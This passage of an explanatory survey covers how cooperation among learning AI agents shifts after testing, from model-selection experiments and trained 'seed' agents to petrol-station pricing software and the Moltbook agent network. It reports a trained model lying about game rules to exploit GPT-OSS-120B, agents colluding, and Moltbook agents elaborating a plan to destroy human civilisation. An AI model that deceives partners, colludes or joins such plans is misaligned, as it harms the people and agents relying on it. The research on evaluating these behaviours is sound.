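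An agent broke its role if it did not propose a change in its own side's direction. This happened most often when one side had only one member, because the feedback favoured giving way. The feedback each agent saw was the actual change divided by the change it had proposed, capped between −1 and 1. Suppose the noise limit is 60 decibels, and a lone bar owner proposes 65 but the group moves it to 58. The bar owner gets −2/5, or −0.4. If the bar owner had proposed 58 and the result had been the same, the feedback would have been 1.

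Role-breaking rose over the six rounds in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and in GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Most of Qwen's rise came right after the first round, while the GPT models usually kept to their roles until about the third round. Sometimes the number of agents that broke their roles was larger than the entire smaller side, so some agents on the larger side must have broken theirs too.

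After DPO training to keep to its role, Qwen rarely broke it in any of the six rounds. In the collusion game, the effect of training wore off within three rounds. The two experiments used different models and different training data, so they don't show which kind of disposition lasts longer. A bar owner that gives way has also become easier to bargain with, which everyone except its client may welcome.

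### Selection of strategies and models

Agents can also inherit strategies. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had language models play a donation game over several generations. A donor gave up some of its resources, and the recipient received twice that amount. Partners changed, but agents could see how others had recently behaved. After each generation, the higher-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

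Cooperation grew over the generations among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored higher than agents based on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which scored higher than those based on GPT-4o. Only the Claude agents improved their scores when they could give up resources to punish others. Results also varied between runs of the same model. The ranking is mainly of historical interest because developers have since replaced all three models, but the experiment showed that inherited text could change how a group played while the weights stayed fixed.

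Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, studied selection among the models themselves. They used the same four games as Liu and colleagues, with whom they share two authors. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers had the models play each other in every combination, first in single games and then with arrangements that can make cooperation pay:

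- With repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 80% after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners changed every round, but each player could see its new partner's recent games.
- With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them, according to a published plan that depended on who else had delegated.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments to one another for particular actions.

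The models wrote the mediators' plans and the contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

The researchers simulated selection in a population that started with equal shares of all six models. Over 1,000 steps, models with better payoffs became more common, as if users kept switching to whichever did best. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

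| Arrangement | Payoff with equal shares | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In single games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, while the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o therefore earned the least, and selection eliminated it along with what little cooperation there was. With mediation, GPT-4o again earned the least, this time partly because it often failed to delegate when delegating would have helped it, so selection against it raised cooperation.

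A model's success also depends on which other models remain in the population. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started with the second-highest payoff but ended with the second-lowest because the population had changed.

These figures were calculated from the recorded match-ups, each repeated three times. No model adapted to the new population, and no new model entered it. The gradual loss of retaliation in Imhof and colleagues' cycle could not occur here, because it depends on new variants appearing occasionally. Tewolde and colleagues point out that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all these arrangements. A population that began with more defectors might therefore have ended up with every model defecting.

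They did not calculate the effect of selection under reputation, because a player's payoff then depends on the whole mix of partners it has met. Without selection, the average payoff under reputation was 0.32 when players saw only their partner's own games and 0.23 when they also saw those of the partner's earlier partners. Shorter histories also tended to work better with reputation, as they had in many of Liu and colleagues' games. With repetition, the number of rounds the models saw (two, three or four) made little difference.

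### Spreading cooperation through argument

A trained agent can also make untrained ones more cooperative by talking to them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *You Only Align Once* (2026), using a game between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team spoke in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperated, each gained 3 points; if both defected, each lost 3; if only one defected, it gained 6 and the other lost 6. These are the payoffs from the first section's game, tripled and then reduced by three. They were multiplied by three in round 5, by five in round 8 and by ten in round 10.

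The researchers call the trained agent a seed. To produce it, they had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and argue for cooperation. They then trained Qwen3-14B on the examples that supported cooperation whatever the other team did, leaving out those that argued for retaliation. In scenarios the seed had not seen in training, teams of five untrained Qwen agents cooperated 24.8% of the time. Replacing one of the five with a seed raised this to 62.2%.

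| Seeds in a team of five | Cooperation when seeds could argue | Cooperation when seeds could only state their vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

A single seed therefore achieved much more by arguing than by voting alone. Its teammates also changed their intended votes in its favour 61 times and against it 28 times.

The last two rows are harder to interpret. Three seeds are a majority, so if they all voted to cooperate, their team would always cooperate. Either silencing the seeds changed how they voted, or the 50% is an average that includes an opposing team that always defected.

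One Qwen seed also raised the cooperation rate among four Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62–70% to 90–94%, depending on the scenario. Among agents based on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the rate rose from 36–46% to 52–79%, with large differences between runs. Prompting can also produce this effect without training. Gemini-3.1-Pro, prompted to promote cooperation, persuaded its Qwen teammates more successfully than the seed did.

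Hsing and colleagues then moved the trained model to Sugarscape, a simulated world where agents need two resources and have to trade to survive. They prompted both trained and untrained agents to exploit others. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades and the untrained ones 21.6%. This shows that the training carried over to a new setting and could withstand a hostile prompt. But each population of 100 was either all trained or all untrained, so the result doesn't show that a few trained agents seeded into a large population could change it.

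The choice of training examples may also limit the method. The seeds had to persuade their own teammates, whose weights were frozen. A selfish opponent that keeps learning would come to exploit a team that always cooperates, so a team facing such opponents would also need members who can argue for retaliation.

### What clearing the memory undoes

A frozen model with an empty memory responds as it did at the start, so deleting the record reverses changes that came from memory or imitation, but only if every agent's record is deleted. In Han and colleagues' collusion game, an agent that lost its own record would still face seven others that had a record of how well colluding had worked. In the mixed-memory trust games, four of the five models cooperated less when they had a short memory and their partner had a long one.

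Clearing the memory can also remove cooperation. Six of the seven models Liu and colleagues tested cooperated in fewer than 6% of trust game rounds when they reasoned without any history, because they could neither reward nor punish a partner. With no memory, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 47% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, more than with 80 remembered rounds but only about half as often as with two. Deleting only the older rounds would therefore have made it more cooperative than deleting all of them.

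In the team game, agents carried only the last result into the next round, not the discussion. The seeds could make their arguments again each round because their disposition was in their weights. When Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with untrained agents after cooperation had become stable, they found that the teams had not fully internalised cooperation.

An agent keeps its inherited strategy after its game history is deleted, as long as the strategy text stays in the prompt. Clearing memory also does not undo selection among models, because it does not bring users back to a model they have abandoned. Testing each model separately would show no change, since selection has changed only the number of users running each one.

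## What tests and field data show about agents in use

When developers test an agent for cooperation, they usually freeze its weights, choose its partners and score what it does. After release, the agent may keep learning, partners the developers didn't choose may learn from it, and the reward that trains it may differ from the test score.

Partners that learn can undo a good result, as the ten-round test in the first section showed, and a change of reward can do as much damage. Suppose a company chooses a purchasing agent because it treated suppliers fairly in a test, then keeps training it on the money it saves. The training now reinforces fairness only where fairness saves money, such as when suppliers offer better terms to a fair buyer.

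A test result will remain accurate only if the tested behaviour is stable while all the agents keep learning. If any agent changes slightly, their joint learning must return them to roughly the same behaviour.

Testing the agents one at a time can't establish this. Suppose two agents share a chore, and each does best when its effort equals 10 minus 1.5 times the other's. If both put in 4, neither gains by changing. A tester who holds one agent at 4 and nudges the other to 4.2 will see the nudged agent return to 4, and the same happens with the roles swapped. But if both are learning, the second agent responds to 4.2 by cutting its effort to 3.7. The first then raises its effort to 4.45, the second drops to about 3.3, and eventually one agent does all the work and the other does none. In the economists' worked example, by contrast, each player changed its effort by only a quarter of its partner's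 change, so a small disturbance died out.

### Unfamiliar partners

Many tests change an agent's partners but keep everyone's weights fixed. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced an influential example, a set of test games for agents trained in groups. Melting Pot separates the physical world of a game, called the substrate, from the other agents in it, called the background population. The substrate includes the map, the objects and the rules.

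Developers may train their agents on a substrate, or game world, in any way they like. In the test, the agents play in that same world with a background population they have never seen, and they are not allowed to learn during the test. The games have two to sixteen players, and most have about eight.

Testing an agent with new partners from a fixed background population can expose an agent that has learned to cooperate only with copies of itself, like the parochial agents in Wang and Wu's theory. If the population includes defectors, the test can also show whether the agent retaliates or lets others exploit it. But an agent that always cooperates can do well among fixed cooperators, because they never learn to exploit it. The test also can't show whether the agent would keep its good behaviour if it kept training with its new partners.

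### Training a learner against the agent

A more demanding test is to freeze the agent and train a new learner against it. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran this test on their two Coins agents, and Piche and colleagues ran it on language models in Trust-and-Split, the game in which the player with the winning rock-paper-scissors hand values the coins more.

Researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, and trained the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B to maximize its own payoff against it. Qwen did badly at first. After about 50 training steps, it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap between their payoffs kept growing.

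Qwen sometimes did this by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these claims. In the example Piche and colleagues show, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and did not consider that Qwen might be lying. These results are averages over three runs. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, the learner began to exploit the model after about 150 steps.

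GPT-OSS-120B was vulnerable partly because it was gullible. A model that checked the rules could have lost less while being just as willing to cooperate, and more reasoning effort might have been enough. A test with honest partners would not have revealed the problem. The method is also fairly cheap. Each run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, and the run against GPT-5 nano cost about $300 more in fees, so an outsider who can buy access to a frozen model can practise exploiting it.

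By contrast, a new learner trained on its own payoff came to cooperate with a frozen agent from Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that led language models to learn tit-for-tat. This result is an average over eight runs, which presumably include the two in which Advantage Alignment had produced greedy agents.

An agent can pass this test without treating its partners especially well. In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents earned 44.9 points a round with partners trained to maximise the pair's total, while those partners earned 37.1. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points with unconditional cooperators, who earned 102.7. One would expect such results from an agent that cooperates to influence its partner, since it has less reason to share if the partner cooperates anyway.

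The tested agent doesn't learn in this procedure. If GPT-OSS-120B had also trained on its own payoff, it would probably have stopped giving up coins to Qwen, and might then have become less generous to honest partners too. An Advantage Alignment agent that met only cooperators might gradually lose its readiness to retaliate, as tit-for-tat populations can. A developer could check for such changes by letting both sides train for a while, then freezing the agent again and bringing in a new learner.

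### What changes between released models

Comparisons of released models show how much cooperativeness can change during development, even though the models are frozen during testing. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three training stages in each of seven open model families. The base models had learned only to predict text, the fine-tuned models had also trained on example answers, and the aligned models had then trained on preferences or rewards.

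Copies of each model played seven games for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. Each model also made single decisions, without any history or mention of future rounds. Six of the games offered two options, one of which counted as cooperating.

Averaged over those six games, extending the visible history from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the fine-tuned models and 10.9 in the aligned models. The loss of cooperation with longer histories described in the last section therefore seems to become stronger after the base stage. Most of the increase appeared after fine-tuning on example answers, and the further increase in the aligned models was small enough to be due to chance.

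With 40 rounds visible, the fine-tuned and aligned models also cooperated less on average than the base models in all six games. But the base models' higher cooperation may not reflect much concern for the other players. In the public goods game, they contributed 59.8% of the time when each contributed point returned 0.8 points to every player, and 57.2% when it returned 0.4. The fine-tuned models' rate fell from 43.2% to 33.7% with the same change. Later training may therefore have made the models more responsive to incentives and to each other's behaviour, as well as less cooperative.

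Results for the last training stage differed between single decisions and repeated play. The table shows the aligned models' cooperation rate minus that of the fine-tuned models, in percentage points, with 40 rounds visible in repeated play. The last column counts the model families in which this difference was lower in repeated play than in single decisions.

| Game | Single decision | Repeated play | Families with a shift against the aligned model |
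|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: pay into a shared pool | +8.6 | −0.8 | 5 of 7 |
| Common resource: hold back from taking more | +3.5 | −7.1 | 5 of 7 |
| Donation: pay to benefit two others | −1.7 | −4.2 | 4 of 7 |
| Volunteer: pay for a benefit that needs only one volunteer | +2.7 | −7.3 | 7 of 7 |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | +1.9 | +1.6 | 3 of 7 |
| Trust: invest, or return part of an investment | −3.9 | +0.2 | 2 of 7 |

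In single decisions in the public goods game, the models were more cooperative on average after the last stage. This average advantage disappeared in repeated play. Results varied widely between model families, and the volunteer game was the only one in which the effect had the same direction in all seven.

The models also reacted to past rounds when no future rounds remained. Liu and colleagues told some of them that the current round of the public goods game was the last. In that round, a player always scores higher by keeping its points, whatever happened before. Still, seeing the real record of earlier rounds lowered contributions by an average of 15.7 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and 12.0 in the aligned ones. Such retaliation could continue even when it no longer gives the partner a reason to cooperate.

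Later training can raise cooperation again. The researchers followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages, and a late round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised average cooperation in single decisions and at both history lengths. But every model after the base stage still lost more cooperation than the base model did when shown a longer history.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Cooperation in OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. The even smaller GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, a 33-fold drop from GPT-4o Mini. The paper also gives a factor of 33 for GPT-5 Mini's defection rate, but its own figures imply that GPT-5 Mini defected about 1.9 times as often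 as GPT-4o Mini. In Google's Flash models, cooperation rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash.

Those models all played one another as well as fixed strategies. Nine larger or newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. GPT-5.4's 48.4% therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5 Mini's 6.3%, and it doesn't show that OpenAI reversed the decline. The paper's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 51,906 given as the total but 54,560 for one of its two parts.

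Affonso also measured how often models cooperated after their opponent cooperated and after it defected. These rates are the p and q from the first section, so their difference roughly measures reciprocity.

| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Degree of reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.83 |
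| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −0.08 |

With the first section's payoffs, where the threshold for cooperation is one third, a selfish learner would tend to learn to cooperate with the first three models and defect against the others. This is a rough guide, because the rates combine several games and many opponents, and the models could respond to more than the last move.

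The rates also don't show how the models' behavior changes at the end of a game. Most games had a known length of ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but allows that it may just not reason backwards from the last round.

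A partner that learned from many such games could take advantage of either model. Against Claude Opus 4.6, it could defect in round ten, when there is no later round for Claude to retaliate in. Against Gemini 3 Pro, it would learn to defect in round nine too, because cooperating then brings no reward in round ten. If Gemini were also learning, it might respond by defecting earlier, and cooperation could break down round by round from the end of the game to the beginning.

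Neither comparison isolates the effect of co-training. Developers can change a model's data, rewards and size all at once between stages or generations, and outsiders can't tell how much of the training involved other learning agents. A change between versions may also be deliberate rather than drift. The practical effect can be the same for anyone who deals with the model, because a model that cooperated last month may no longer do so after an update.

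### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Field data on agents that may be learning from one another come from the petrol market, where cooperation between sellers is unwelcome because it keeps prices high for customers. Two neighbouring petrol stations face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Both earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other.

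In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They found that adopting the software raised a station's margin (the difference between the retail and wholesale price) only if the station had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software.

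An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives more detail on markets with two stations. When both stations adopted the software, the average margin rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38%, compared with markets where neither did. Prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or two euros on a 50-litre tank. When only one station adopted it, neither margins nor prices changed on average. In a later summary with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report a rise of almost 40% for markets of two or three stations.

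According to the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Over a similar period, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own price, while their response to price increases did not change. A station gains little by undercutting such a rival, because the rival lowers its price too before many customers have switched.

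If the software learned this, the sellers in effect became more cooperative over time. But the researchers had to infer from prices both that stations had adopted the software and that it had learned. Stations don't publish what software they use, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes occurred within four weeks. The 2021 draft classified about 30% of stations as adopters. The later version looked for a partly different set of four changes and classified about 20% as adopters.

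Better-run stations might be more likely both to buy software and to earn high margins. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as an indirect sign of support from its headquarters. The comparison with stations that had no local competitors also helps, because their margins should have risen too if the software had merely predicted demand better.

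These comparisons make it likely that the software weakened competition, but not necessarily through learning. Responding faster to rivals' prices could have a similar effect. Suppose each of two stations earns 10 euros an hour while both prices are high. A station that undercuts earns 14 an hour until its rival matches the cut, after which both earn 7. If prices start high again every morning, a station that undercuts earns 294 euros a day when its rival takes 18 hours to respond, compared with 240 if it keeps its price high. When the rival responds after one hour, the station that undercuts earns only 175. A fixed rule that always matches cuts quickly would therefore be enough to discourage undercutting, without any learning.

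In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) develop a more general model of this kind. They show that when all firms use fast automated pricing, the firms can sustain collusive prices without the usual strategies of collusion. But the delay of about a year fits learning better than speed, which should have had an effect straight away. Managers may also have taken a year to adjust the settings or to trust the software with higher prices. Clark and Ershov add that nobody outside the companies knows whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, its supplier could have acted as a link between them. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

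Simulations give mixed results, because prices depend on the learning method. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) compared several methods in simulated markets with two sellers. Prices stayed clearly above the competitive level only when both sellers used UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithms, which tend to retry options they have little data on, in case those options are profitable. Sellers using the other methods ended close to the competitive price.

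Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. The authorities would be looking for the same reciprocity that developers want in agents that cooperate for good purposes. Like developers, they would also face the problem that an agent can keep learning after it is tested. If the German software did learn to punish price cuts over about a year, a test on the day of adoption would have missed it.

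### The Moltbook agent community

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and reply to one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues that its conversations show how safety breaks down when agents develop without human correction. In one thread it describes, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others joined and began to write its doctrines. In another, agents added details to a plan for destroying human civilisation instead of objecting to it.

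Such examples can show that something happened at least once, but not how often it happens or whether it is becoming more common. Wang and colleagues don't report how many threads they read, how many went well or how the same agents behaved earlier. They also don't show that the agents' weights or memories changed, so an agent that joins in with an extreme post may just be responding to the text in front of it, as it would have on its first day. Wang and colleagues treat Moltbook as closed to human influence, but they don't establish that people had no part in the posts.

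Some of the threads can also be interpreted in more than one way. When an agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others joked about it but also warned against using it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues describe this as collusion, but the warnings could equally be seen as help. Under either interpretation, we can't tell whether the agents had become more or less cooperative. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same agents over time, count how often they helped or exploited one another, and record any changes to their memory or weights.

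The paper also offers a mathematical argument that safety tends to decline in a group that learns only from its own output. Wang and colleagues prove that such a group can't gain information about human safety standards from one round of training to the next. But their proof allows the amount of information to stay the same, so to derive a decline they also assume that behaviour missing from the training data becomes less likely.

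That assumption is plausible for rare behaviour. If a response appears in one of every 1,000 outputs on average, a batch of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Occasional attempts at cooperation could disappear this way among agents that nearly always defect, just as retaliation can among cooperators.

Wang and colleagues ran two systems of agents based on Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds each. In one, an agent that wrote questions and an agent that answered them trained on each other's output. In the other, agents talked and stored summaries of what they had learned. Over time, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often in both systems, and answers to factual questions became less accurate. In the system that trained its weights, average harmfulness rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The system with stored summaries lost its resistance to harmful requests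 more slowly, but its accuracy fell faster. These results show agents changing as they learn from one another, but the tests measured safety and truthfulness, not whether the agents became more or less cooperative with each other.
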